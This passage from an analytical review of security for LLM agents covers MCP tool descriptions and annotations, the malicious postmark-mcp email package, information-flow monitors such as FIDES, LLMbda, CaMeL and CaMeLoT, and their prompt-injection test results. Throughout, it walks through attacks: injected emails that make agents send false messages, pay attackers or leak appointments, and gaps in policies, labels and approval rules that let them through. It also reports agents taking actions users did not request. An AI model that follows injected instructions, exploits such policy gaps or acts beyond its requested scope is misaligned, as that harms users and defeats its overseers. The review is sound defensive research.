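The inconsistencies are concentrated in a small share of servers. Those with three or more inconsistent tools make up 8.27% of the collection but hold 60.3% of the cases. An operator who picks servers carefully may therefore encounter far fewer inconsistencies than average, but a single bad server may contain several wrong descriptions. Shi and colleagues also report that, on servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools share the server's most common type of inconsistency. They suggest that shared templates and habits are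 responsible, which may be right. The 66% figure is less striking than it looks, though, because on a server with two such tools the most common type must cover at least half of them.

### How many DCIChecker missed

The reported recall, meaning the share of inconsistent tools that the detector catches, is 97.46%. It comes from the sample of 400, which contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had called inconsistent and 200 that it had called consistent. Two of the researchers checked each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 errors in the inconsistent group and 5 in the consistent group:

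recall in the sample = 192 / (192 + 5) = 97.46%.

In the full collection the two groups are far from equal. DCIChecker called 1,907 tools inconsistent and 15,123 consistent, so an error rate of 5 in 200 among the consistent ones matters much more than it does in the sample. Applying both error rates to all the audited tools gives

correctly flagged ≈ 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831

missed ≈ 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378

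recall ≈ 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%.

By this estimate, about 2,209 tools, or 13% of those audited, are inconsistent. The estimate is very uncertain because the number of misses is extrapolated from only five tools. A standard 95% interval for 5 in 200 runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which would put recall between roughly 68% and 94%. The calculation also assumes that the human checkers were right.

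For a security proof, a missed omission is worse than a false alarm, so an operator might prefer to ask only whether a tool is inconsistent. In the sample, this check caught every inconsistent tool, and about four in five of the tools it flagged were inconsistent. The even split inflates this figure too. In the full collection, the same check would flag roughly 5,700 tools, of which about 2,200 would be inconsistent, and people would have to review all 5,700.

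### What a consistent description still leaves out

An accurate description can still be useless for writing a specification. "Sends an email" is true of most email tools, but a person filling in R(f) and W(f) needs to know whether the tool also saves a copy, and where. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), a separate group at Tongji University, collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. About 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned security restrictions or guidance against misuse. Only 234 of the tools had an output schema, which could help a specification's author decide whether different fields need different labels.

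Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 servers for 18 kinds of flaw in accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. Repeated tool names turned up on 73% of the servers. Two less common flaws have more to do with specifications:

- On 3,449 servers, a description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter. The reader rule needs to know which argument holds the recipients, and it can pass a dangerous call if it checks the wrong one.
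- On 3,093 servers, a description of the return value was missing. Whoever writes the specification then has to find out some other way whether the result may contain private data or text from strangers.

These are counts of servers, so they cannot be added to the Fudan figures for tools or compared with them directly.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when several servers do the same job. Models chose the server whose description met the researchers' standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. This gives developers a reason to write better descriptions, but not necessarily honest ones, since the model chooses from the text without access to the code.

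Source code cannot show how an operator has configured a particular deployment or whether access controls work there, so *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, tested live servers. DCIChecker has the same limit. A tool may read whichever folder its configuration file names, and that folder may hold press releases at one company and salary records at another, so the same code needs a different label at each. The Fudan collection also covers only Python servers and counts rarely used tools the same as popular ones.

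### MCP's annotations

MCP has a more structured way to describe effects. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains them and their defaults:

| Annotation | Question | Default if absent |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they destroy something rather than only add to it? | Yes |
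| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside entities rather than a closed domain? | Yes |

Like a sound specification, the defaults are cautious. A client should assume that an unannotated tool can change or destroy data and interact with external systems. But annotations are only hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. The protocol's maintainers decided to let each client choose how much weight to give the hints.

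Even accurate annotations would not be enough for a proof, because they don't specify what data a tool reads, who may read that data, or who receives what the tool sends. For example, a search tool that passes every search term to an analytics company and one that passes the term only to the search engine could both plausibly count as read-only and open-world, but the reader rule has to treat them differently.

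Many tools have no annotations, though the share depends heavily on the sample. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26% of the tools had none. One publisher had supplied 45% of the tools, each with all four annotations set, and without that publisher the share with none rose to 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) used a smaller random sample of 2,766 tools and found that 58.8% had no annotations. On each server in that sample, either all the tools had annotations or none did. On the popular servers that Shi, Fu and colleagues studied, about 82% of the tools had none.

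These counts cover what servers declare, not what the tools do. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared annotations with code for tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of such tools in the registry (95% interval 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own.

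Under the protocol's defaults, a missing annotation should lead to more caution, so the dangerous case is a destructive tool annotated as safe. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every client asked the user before calling any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, destructive calls would still go through unapproved in 5.4% of the combinations of tool and client. The figure rose to at least 10.6% when they included destructive tools that their search program had failed to flag.

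Some of those annotations may be defensible. Language models made the classifications, and when people rechecked a sample, every disagreement about destructiveness was over an action that the models had classified as destructive but the people considered reversible or harmless.

Of the 41 open-source clients and development kits in the study, 39 ignored the destructive annotation. They either asked the user whether or not a tool had it, or never asked.

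As of March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one together, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps in their own use of MCP. Another would add a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three would each add a single flag, named unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

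Several of the proposals address what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. One commenter suggested a flag for each of these properties, so that a client could refuse to allow all three in one session. These flags would bring annotations much closer to what FIDES needs. The flag for private data would correspond to a confidentiality label on the tool's result, and the flag for untrusted content to an integrity label. The flag for sending data would correspond to a list of recipients, but a yes-or-no flag would not show whether a recipient was the user's manager or a stranger.

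Annotations could still be false even with a better vocabulary. The blog post's test for each proposed annotation is whether it is a hint or a contract. According to the post, anything whose value depends on being true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. A tool specification is a contract by that test, because it is only useful if it is true.

### The email tool that changed after two days

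In September 2025, postmark-mcp, a package for sending email from AI assistants, began secretly copying every message to an address its developer controlled, according to the security company Koi. Koi traced the change to one new line of code in version 1.0.16. Earlier versions had matched the tool's description. Koi reported that the developer had taken the code from the official MCP server of Postmark, an email delivery company, and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages.

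Postmark confirmed the hidden copies and said it had nothing to do with the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16.

The scale is less certain. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total. It also reported that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the package was harmless for only two days, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's account that it had become part of developers' daily routine.

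A proof that relies on a tool's specification stops holding as soon as the tool departs from it, whether for two days or two years. If an operator had read all the code on 16 September and written a specification in which the only recipients were those named in the call, the specification would have been sound until the operator installed the new version. After that, the monitor would have kept checking only the named recipients, and the hidden copies would have gone out unchecked, as with the mail server that copies messages to a logging company.

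Comparing the tool's old and new descriptions would not have helped, because by Koi's account the update changed only the one line. A program like DCIChecker might have caught the change, but only if it could read JavaScript and somebody had rerun it on the new version. A clean result from 16 September would have been correct but would no longer have applied a day later.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but existing installations kept working and sending the hidden copies. Their operators at least had the code on their own machines and could look at line 231. About half of the 18,688 servers in Trofimov and Novikov's registry snapshot offer a remote connection, and the owner of a server used that way can change its code without the operator installing anything.

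## How a policy can be satisfied while harm occurs

If every tool does exactly what its specification lists and no vendor ever changes a tool, a proof like the one for FIDES applies to the running agent. The proof establishes that every tool call obeyed the security policy, so people's protection depends on what the policy's author chose to forbid.

### FIDES's two policies, apart and together

Costa and colleagues label each value with a pair, integrity first and confidentiality second. Their trust rule permits a consequential call to a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ only if

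label(decision to call f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = (trusted, any).

One untrusted argument therefore blocks the call.

Their reader rule covers each argument that a tool sends out. Let S be the argument's reader set, and let R be everyone who can read the channel, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat. The call may run only if

R ⊆ S.

| Rules in force | What they stop | What they still permit |
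|---|---|---|
| Trust rule alone | Any consequential call that untrusted data influenced | A trusted request that sends a confidential file to the wrong person |
| Reader rule alone | Any message to someone outside the data's reader set | An injected instruction to delete a file, or to email data to its permitted readers |
| Both | Injected calls, and messages to people outside the reader set | Mistakes based on trusted data, if they send nothing to outsiders |

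The reader rule limits what a prompt injection attack can achieve, but Costa and colleagues point out that it does not prevent prompt injection on its own. If everyone on the finance team may read budgets, an attacker's email could still make the agent send an unfinished budget to the whole team.

The trust rule alone prevents attackers, but not users, from causing a release of confidential data. Costa and colleagues treat the releases that remain as intentional, because they happen only when everything that influenced the call is trusted. This is reasonable when the user spells out the release, but less so when a model has to infer what the user meant. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misread requests and make needless calls even when all the data is trusted. If Ana asks the agent to send the sales figures to Sam, the model may pick the wrong Sam from her address book. With both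 rules on, the wrong Sam gets the figures only if he is one of their permitted readers.

FIDES checks these rules before tool calls but not before the agent answers the user. Costa and colleagues consider such answers inconsequential, though they note that a developer could add a check there too. Without that check, an attacker's email might lead the agent to tell Ana that a supplier has changed its bank details. Ana could then make the payment herself, and no monitor would check it.

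### An email tool that does not check the recipient

Garby and colleagues put the policy inside the tool. In their examples, an LLMbda label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. Before their send_email function queues a message, it checks that

label(subject + body) ⊆ {S}.

The subject and body must therefore be trusted, although they may be secret. The function does not check the recipient's label at all.

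In one test case, a user asks an agent to find an email about a meeting and send a reminder. Someone has added an instruction to the email to send a cancellation instead, giving a family emergency as the reason. An ordinary tool-calling agent sent the cancellation. The LLMbda agent first wrote a plan with a fixed subject and body, used a quarantined model only to extract the sender's address from the email, and sent the reminder.

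Noninterference explains why this works for any injected text. Take two versions of the email, e and e′, and run the same plan on both. If the message passes the check each time, then

subject(e) = subject(e′) and body(e) = body(e′),

apart from any random variation in what a model writes from trusted data. There is no such equation for the recipient, so to(e) and to(e′) may differ.

That suits a reply, because the right recipient is whoever wrote the email. The address has to come from untrusted data, so a rule requiring a trusted recipient would block the reply. If the attacker tricks the quarantined model into returning a different address, a stranger receives a routine reminder whose wording the attacker could not change.

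Suppose that Ana asks the agent to reply to her latest email with the time of her next appointment. In Garby and colleagues' example data, the calendar is secret and the email is untrusted. The body of the reply has the label {S}, so it passes the check. If the attacker's email again produces a false address, the appointment time goes to the attacker. The theorem still holds, because it rules out secrets in values labelled public, and the queued message is labelled secret. The labels do not record that a mail server will deliver the message to the attacker.

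Garby and colleagues mention a version of the function that sends a secret body only to addresses on an allow-list. This version would stop the leak, but it would also refuse to send one to a new client who was not yet on the list. The two versions differ only in their policy and need the same specification of what the mail server does.

### Reader sets that admit the wrong people

A policy that does check recipients needs a record of who may read each piece of data. Suppose only Ana and Bo may read a price list. Ana pastes part of it into a draft email to Cy, a contractor, intending to remove the confidential rows later. She forgets and asks the agent to correct the spelling and send the draft.

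The agent labels every email, including drafts, by its sender and recipients, as in Costa and colleagues' tests. The draft's reader set is therefore {Ana, Cy}, and the reader rule allows the email:

{Cy} ⊆ {Ana, Cy}.

If the label had followed the text from the original document, the reader set would have been

{Ana, Bo} ∩ {Ana, Cy} = {Ana},

and the monitor would have blocked the email. But Ana copied the text by hand, outside the agent, so the monitor had no record of where it came from. The mail tool did what its specification lists and reported the true sender and recipient. The mistake was to assume that anyone to whom an email is addressed may read what is in it. With this rule, addressing a draft to somebody is enough to give that person permission to receive it.

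The same thing could happen with calendars. Nikolaou and colleagues describe how CaMeL can derive a calendar event's readers from the user and the invitees. If Ana pastes the price list into the event's description and invites Cy, he becomes a permitted reader of the prices.

Mailing lists add another record that can be wrong. Suppose that, according to the policy's records, the address pricing-team reaches Ana and Bo, but an administrator has since added Cy. If Ana sends the price list to that address, the monitor checks the recorded members and allows the email, which Cy also receives. For the rule to protect the list, two conditions must hold:

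real members ⊆ recorded members ⊆ permitted readers.

The monitor checks only the second. The first is like soundness for a tool specification, because the record may include extra names but must not omit any.

Extra names in a group's membership record are safe only if the record is used just to determine who receives a message. They are dangerous if developers also use it to decide who may read the group's documents. If Dan has left the team but remains in the record, his name will block some harmless emails to the team. It will also make him a permitted reader of the team's documents, so the agent may send them to him. No single cautious rule for maintaining the record works for both uses. Even a record that is accurate when a message is sent can omit people who will read it, because many group chats show old messages to people who join later.

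### Endorsement

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data. An endorsement allows this by relabelling the data as trusted. Once a program can endorse data, the protection the trust rule provides is limited by which endorsements somebody has chosen to allow.

Garby and colleagues give a cautious example in which an agent acknowledges incoming emails and puts a category in the subject line. A quarantined model reads the email and proposes a category. The program maps the proposal to one of a fixed list of tags, endorses the result and passes it to send_email, which would reject it without the endorsement. With n tags, an attacker can convey at most log₂ n bits through the subject, or three bits if there are eight tags.

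A limit on bits restricts what an attacker can write, but it does not measure the damage a choice can do. If one tag is "approved" and that tag triggers a refund, the attacker can trigger a refund by choosing it.

FIDES offers a similar option by adding a data type to each label. Types that can carry more information stand higher in the order:

Boolean ⊑ fixed list of values ⊑ string.

A policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer in a consequential call while rejecting an untrusted string. The join of two Boolean types is Boolean, so the label does not show how many answers influenced a decision. Ten yes-or-no questions about an attacker's email have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, but each answer's label still suggests one bit. Garby and colleagues note that Costa and colleagues did not use the option of accepting untrusted Booleans in their own evaluation.

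LLMbda limits what an endorsement can change. The new label is

label(control flow) ⊔ (chosen integrity, old confidentiality).

A secret value therefore stays secret after endorsement. If a program reaches an endorsement only because of untrusted data, the label of the control flow also keeps the result untrusted. The theorem that endorsement cannot cause secrets to leak depends on this labelling rule. However, the developer decides which part of a label counts as integrity. If the developer classified the whole label as integrity, an endorsement could remove any label and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

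Endorsement can still let a secret reach the wrong person if the policy makes confidentiality depend on trust. Suppose the policy for send_email allowed a secret body to go to any trusted address. A plan that endorsed an address taken from an attacker's email would pass the check, and Ana's appointment would reach the attacker, still labelled secret. An allow-list would prevent this because endorsing an address doesn't add it to the list.

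In Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, the planning model decides what to endorse. It writes a program for the user's task, tests it on made-up data and repairs any errors before the program runs on real data. The model writes the endorsements before any outside data can influence it, so an injected instruction cannot make it add one.

But the model also has to endorse data without seeing it. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the plan must endorse whatever payee and amount the file contains, and in two test runs Randori paid an attacker who had replaced the file. In effect, a language model writes part of the policy for each task, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely.

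They describe two ways to restrict endorsement. The first stops endorsed code from generating code that contains further endorsements, and the second allows endorsement only of values from a small set. Neither would distinguish a genuine bill from a false one. The second would block both unless the payee and amount came from a short list of expected values.

### Harms that no flow rule describes

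Labels record where a value came from and who may read it, but not whether it is correct. Suppose Ana tells the agent to pay a bill of $98.70 and the model enters $987.00. Her request, the decision to pay and every argument are trusted, and the bank is permitted to see the payment details, so both FIDES policies allow the call. A policy author could add a limit on payments, but a limit low enough to catch this error might also block Ana's rent payment.

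A misleading summary is harder to prevent. Suppose the agent reads three trusted reports that Ana's manager is allowed to read. Two describe a serious delay and one describes good progress. If the agent's summary for the manager mentions only the progress, every sentence in it may be accurate, and its labels are the same as those of a fair summary. A monitor would have to compare the meaning of the summary with that of the reports to block it, which a check on labels cannot do.

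An agent may also take permitted actions that nobody requested. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, identifies this as a recurring weakness. Access rules determine whether a type of action is permitted, but not whether the user wants it now. One paper in Rashidi's review used 500 scenarios to measure how often coding agents took unrequested steps. For Claude Code, the rate was 0.0% when the prompt stated the authorised scope and 17.1% when it did not. The tasks were benign, and the agents already had the permissions they used. Trust and reader rules would not stop unrequested steps that relied on trusted data and sent nothing to outsiders.

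### Requirements about the order of actions

CaMeL's policy functions judge one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to express requirements about a whole run. Their example is an agent that handles alerts in a company's security operations centre. It may isolate a computer from the network, but only after certain checks, and it must not leave an incident ticket open. The requirement about tickets can be written in temporal logic, which describes what must hold over time:

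Always(ticket created ⇒ Eventually(ticket resolved or escalated)).

No individual call violates this rule, because the violation is a missing call. A monitor could detect at the end of the run that the ticket was still open, but the agent would have finished its other actions by then.

CaMeLoT checks such rules before the agent calls any tool. It converts the planning model's program into a finite set of states and possible steps, and a model checker searches these for a path that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT sends the planning model a description of the path and requests a new plan. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject safe plans. It also cannot check facts that emerge only during a run, such as who has access to a shared file. It covers 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo, and CaMeL still has to check reader sets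 while the plan runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT and a simplified version of CaMeL on seven rules, using one safe plan and seven unsafe variations. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe variations, while the simplified CaMeL caught only the one that passed an untrusted address to a blocking tool. The test shows what each system can express, but not how often it would stop real failures, because the researchers chose rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express and gave the simplified version only two restricted tools.

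A language model wrote plans from four requests designed to produce unsafe ones. CaMeLoT caught all four, and CaMeL caught none. In one request, the user reports a colleague's suspicion about a computer and tells the agent to isolate the computer without the required approval. The instruction is trusted because it comes from the user, but following it breaks the company's procedure.

Rules about order can also fail to capture what their authors meant. Each plan below satisfies one of the formal rules in the test but defeats the rule's apparent purpose.

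| Intended requirement | What the formal rule checks | A bad plan that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a computer is affected before isolating it | A confirmation call comes before any isolation call | The agent confirms one computer and isolates another |
| Get human approval before a drastic action | A call requesting approval comes first | The agent requests approval and acts without using the answer |
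| Resolve or escalate every ticket | A resolving or escalating call follows each creation | The agent opens two tickets and resolves only the second |
| Do not isolate a computer immediately after scanning attachments | The next step after the scan is not an isolation call | The agent inserts an irrelevant step between the two |

The approval rule has this weakness even in the plan that Nikolaou and colleagues treat as safe. The plan requests approval and then isolates the computer in the next step without checking the reply. The approval tool might stop the plan if the response team refuses, but the rule does not require it to.

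Another of the seven rules requires the agent to eventually isolate the computer. This makes sense in the test scenario, where the computer is probably compromised. If the rule applied to every alert, the agent would have to disconnect computers even after false alarms.

### The assumption that the policy's author is right

Rashidi's review covers 39 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, on what happens when an agent's decisions reach the computer it runs on. According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in them relies on a trustworthy author having specified the policy correctly. The papers examine whether the system enforces that policy, but none studies policies that are too permissive by mistake, contradict themselves or grant broad access because a developer was short of time.

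This finding rests on the absence of results in one search, which Rashidi acknowledges was not exhaustive. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from their own survey of enforcement systems for agents. They say these systems faithfully enforce a flawed policy when given one.

Rashidi suggests that errors in writing policies may cause at least as much risk as failures to enforce them. A program called ShellSieve tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. A list that bans one form of a command but overlooks an equivalent form arguably contains an authoring error, so the result is some evidence that people write such rules badly. The evidence is indirect, because lists of commands differ from policies about labels and readers, and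 Rashidi calls for a separate study of errors in access policies.

Choi and colleagues define a policy gap as the set of cases in which the written policy and the required one give different answers:

gap = {(situation, action) : written(situation, action) ≠ required(situation, action)}.

In one example, an airline's written policy lets an agent offer compensation to eligible customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their booking. The airline meant to compensate these customers for the delay even if they kept their booking unchanged. An agent that follows the written policy therefore refuses some customers the airline meant to compensate.

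In this example the written policy is too strict, as in the examples Choi and colleagues give for their two other types of gap. Customers who are wrongly refused may complain, which gives the company a chance to find the error. A policy that is too permissive may produce no complaints. Cy, for instance, has little reason to report receiving a price list.

An explicit policy is arguably still an improvement, because people can read and correct it. Garby and colleagues made endorsement a visible operation so that a reviewer can find each place where a program relaxes the rules. Corrections can also take little work. The check in send_email is a single line, and if someone adds a condition on the recipient, the existing theorem covers the new version without another proof.

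Choi and colleagues argue that finding the gap is harder than editing the text. A reviewer could read the check in send_email, agree that subjects and bodies should be trusted, and never think about the recipient. A mailing list's true membership may not appear in the policy. Since Randori writes new endorsements for every task, a reviewer would also have to read each plan before it ran.

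## What attack tests show when their authors wrote the labels and policies

Reading a policy may not reveal what its author overlooked, so developers also test agents by attacking them. FIDES and LLMbda both have excellent results in such tests. But the people who built each agent also labelled the data and wrote the policies for its tools, which limits what others can conclude from a good score.

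### Labels chosen after the attacks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, which an attacker tries to make the agent carry out by planting text in data the agent will read. Costa and colleagues used an attack whose text names the agent's actual tools, and paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

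AgentDojo's data has no labels, so Costa and colleagues had to supply them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it. If any attack used the body of an email, for example, all email bodies became untrusted.

Costa and colleagues already knew where the attacks would come from when they labelled the test data. This gave them a clear baseline for comparing agent designs, because labelling mistakes could not distort the results. But it also meant that no attack in the test could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. Someone who labels a real company's data has to guess where attacks will come from.

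The table shows how many injections succeeded when GPT-4o ran the agent. The basic planner is the plain agent loop. The last column excludes cases that Costa and colleagues checked by hand and rejected.

| Agent | Successes counted by AgentDojo | Successes after manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy checks | 160 | 152 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 23 | 21 |
| Basic planner with policy checks | 20 | 0 |
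| FIDES with policy checks | 3 | 0 |

The paper's separate counts for the basic planner with checks add up to 18, not 20. Hiding untrusted text in variables prevented most attacks by itself. But FIDES can open a variable and continue, and without policy checks nothing stops it from then following the attacker's instructions. A much simpler defence, in which the model discards unneeded tools before it starts, did about as well as FIDES without checks, with 20 successes after review.

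### What the manual review removed

Some of the rejected cases were counting errors. In one Slack attack, AgentDojo recorded a success when the model requested an invitation for a new user, even though the monitor blocked the request.

In other cases, Costa and colleagues had to judge what counted as harm. One travel attack made the agent create a calendar event with no participants, which the policy allowed because the event leaked nothing. The policy also allowed an injected Slack message if it contained no links and everyone in the channel could already read the information in it. Another attack made the agent recommend a place to the user as "incredibly gorgeous". They excluded it because it did not alter the agent's actions or leak confidential data.

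These exclusions are defensible, and Costa and colleagues explain them openly, but a user who finds an attacker's event in her calendar might disagree with them. If an action that the policy allows can't count as an attack, part of the zero result is true by definition, and a more permissive policy could also score zero. Costa and colleagues carefully claim only that enforcement prevents all attacks "that violate the designed policies".

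They also describe a user task that succeeded although they had expected the policy to block it. The user asks the agent to change her bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. To judge this properly, the agent would have to read the subject lines, which are untrusted, and the monitor would then forbid the password change. Instead, the model classified a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading any subject lines. The amounts counted as trusted, so the change broke no rule.

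There was no attacker in this case, and the user got what she wanted. But the labelling rule treated the amount as trusted only because no AgentDojo attack used it. A stranger who sends money chooses the amount as well as the subject line, and could in principle influence this decision through data labelled trusted. The benchmark has no such attack, so the zero doesn't show whether that label is safe.

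### Task scores from 2025

The task completion scores come from GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. With no attacks and with policy checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments with GPT-4o and 61% with o1. The basic planner completed 42% with GPT-4o and 44% with o1 when the checks were on, and 84% with either model when they were off.

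Some of the failures came from mistakes with FIDES's variables, which newer models would probably make less often. Newer models still could not complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment by design if the planner has read the file. The monitor should block attacks on newer models too, because it applies the same rules whichever model makes the request.

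### Randori and its eleven bank tools

Garby and colleagues ran a more recent test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using Randori, their agent written in LLMbda. They wrote its eleven tools as LLMbda functions acting on a simulated bank account and a small set of files, and gave the tools their security policies. They paired 16 user tasks with 9 attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three models:

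16 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 attacked runs.

Two attacks succeeded, both with GPT-5.2. These were the two runs in which Randori endorsed a payment from a file that the attacker had replaced. Garby and colleagues consider this attack out of scope for information-flow defences, because only the meaning of the text distinguishes the false request from a genuine one.

They add that the attack fails if the agent cannot endorse anything. This follows from the policy, which requires a trusted recipient for a payment. Their experiment adds little evidence, because they ran the version without endorsement only on the other two models, which had already resisted every attack with endorsement available.

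Most of the 1,296 runs also tested attacks that were easy to block. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that an honest plan for the user's task would never include. Randori writes its plan before it sees any outside data, so these attacks generally fail whether or not the labels are right. The other 47 pairs test the labels better, and the attacker succeeded in 2 of 423 runs on them. Garby and colleagues calculate that, because the runs repeat the same pairs, even a model with a perfect score on these 47 could have a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

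The labels and policies deserve more attention than the score, because two groups seem to have given opposite labels to the same field of the same simulated bank, and both reported almost no successful attacks. Garby and colleagues' list of the eleven tools marks only one output as untrusted, the text of files. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted, so if the list is complete, the subject line of an incoming payment is trusted. Costa and colleagues labelled that subject line untrusted.

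The listed policies also treat similar actions differently. An immediate payment needs a trusted recipient, but a scheduled payment needs only a trusted amount. Under the rules as listed, an attacker's file could supply the recipient of a scheduled payment without any endorsement. Garby and colleagues say they deliberately made their policies less strict than CaMeL's for a proof of concept, so this gap may be a known simplification, but readers could not detect it from the attack score.

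### Why lost tasks lead to looser policies

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 unattacked runs (66.7%) with its policies off and 18 (37.5%) with them on. These runs cover just 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are wide, at about 23 and 27 percentage points. With MiMo-v2.5, the number of completed runs fell similarly, from 34 to 18.

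The policies prevented very few attacks. Among the attacked runs that finished with GPT-5.2, one of 240 attacks succeeded with the policies off and none of 231 succeeded with them on. CaMeL's separation of planning from untrusted data had already stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark. A developer who saw only these results, 14 lost runs and one prevented attack, might reasonably conclude that the policies were too strict.

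That conclusion could be wrong, because a benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can search for one that only the policies would stop. But users complain about lost tasks every day, and they may not notice when a policy prevents an attack.

Both groups relaxed their rules in ways that help agents complete tasks. In their tests, Costa and colleagues dropped the trust rule's requirement that arguments be trusted, and 21 of the 27 tools, including one that sends money, used this looser rule alone. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the rule allows the payment even if the account number comes from an untrusted file, as long as the planner passes the number along without reading it. For five other tools, including the one that sends email, a call can go ahead if it satisfies either the trust rule or the reader rule.

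Garby and colleagues relied on endorsement. Allowing it raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 out of 48 for one model and from 26 to 31 for another, but it also made the two successful attacks possible. They argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile, and it may be for a user who wants the agent to pay whatever a file says.

Randori, whose enforcement is always on, completed 75% of the unattacked runs with GPT-5.2, twice the share that CaMeL completed with its policies on. Garby and colleagues present this as security "at essentially no utility cost". But Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better design and how much from looser rules.

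### What a count of blocked attacks can establish

These tests show that the monitors can run with real models, and that they enforced the given rules on the given tools against the attacks the researchers tried. The tests would probably also have caught implementation mistakes, such as forgetting to connect the policy check to the payment tool.

Attack tests are less reliable at finding subtle faults, even in the monitor. With its policies enabled, CaMeL resisted all 588 attacks that ran to completion across the two models. Yet none of those attacks exposed the gaps in its tracking that Garby and colleagues had found.

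Kravchenko and colleagues report no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded runs of APPA, and qualify the result with "under the evaluated policies". If those runs were independent, a standard calculation would put the true attack success rate below about 0.23% for further runs of the same kind. An agent connected to another company's servers would run under different conditions. Its tools might have effects that their specifications omit, and more runs on the original tools would not reveal them.

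### Equal attack rates with different causes

Two defences can also get the same score for different reasons, and the difference can matter later. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) compared two pairs of defences in 30 malicious scenarios with 12 variants of the attack. The first pair consisted of ordinary programs. One refused high-risk actions unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and the other restricted the arguments of each call. The second pair combined a keyword filter with a prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content.

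No attack succeeded against either pair of defenses. With the gate and argument check, the model requested the harmful action in about half of the attacked cases, and the programs refused every time. With the pair that used the prompt, the model requested the action in 23% of cases but usually left the arguments blank, so nothing happened. That pair's success against attacks therefore depended on how one model reacted to one prompt. The pair with the prompt also blocked all 20 legitimate tasks in the test, while the gate and argument check allowed all 20.

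Yin then ran both pairs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 attacked runs each. The attack succeeded in 4.3% of runs with no defence, 1.9% (11 runs) with the prompt and filter, and 0.5% (3 runs) with the gate. The difference between the two defences falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Yin's gate is simpler than FIDES or LLMbda and has no proof behind it. Its failures are still instructive because Yin wrote rules for tools someone else had designed. All three successful attacks changed the user's password. The gate classed password changes as high-risk, but its rule checked the recipient against an approved list. A password change has no recipient, so the rule did not block it.

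Another mistake led to no successful attacks. The gate looked for recipients in arguments with names such as "recipient" and "to", but AgentDojo's email tool names them "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate never checked an email's recipients. Yin notes that none of the published attack rates depends on this error.

The gate also helped only in the bank environment, and made no measurable difference to the attack rate in AgentDojo's travel, office and Slack environments. Its approved list worked for bank accounts, which the benchmark lists in advance, but suited the other environments poorly because people there often have good reasons to contact someone new. Even in the bank, one user task is to pay a new landlord whose account number the attacker also uses elsewhere in the benchmark, so no fixed list can allow the rent payment and still block the theft.

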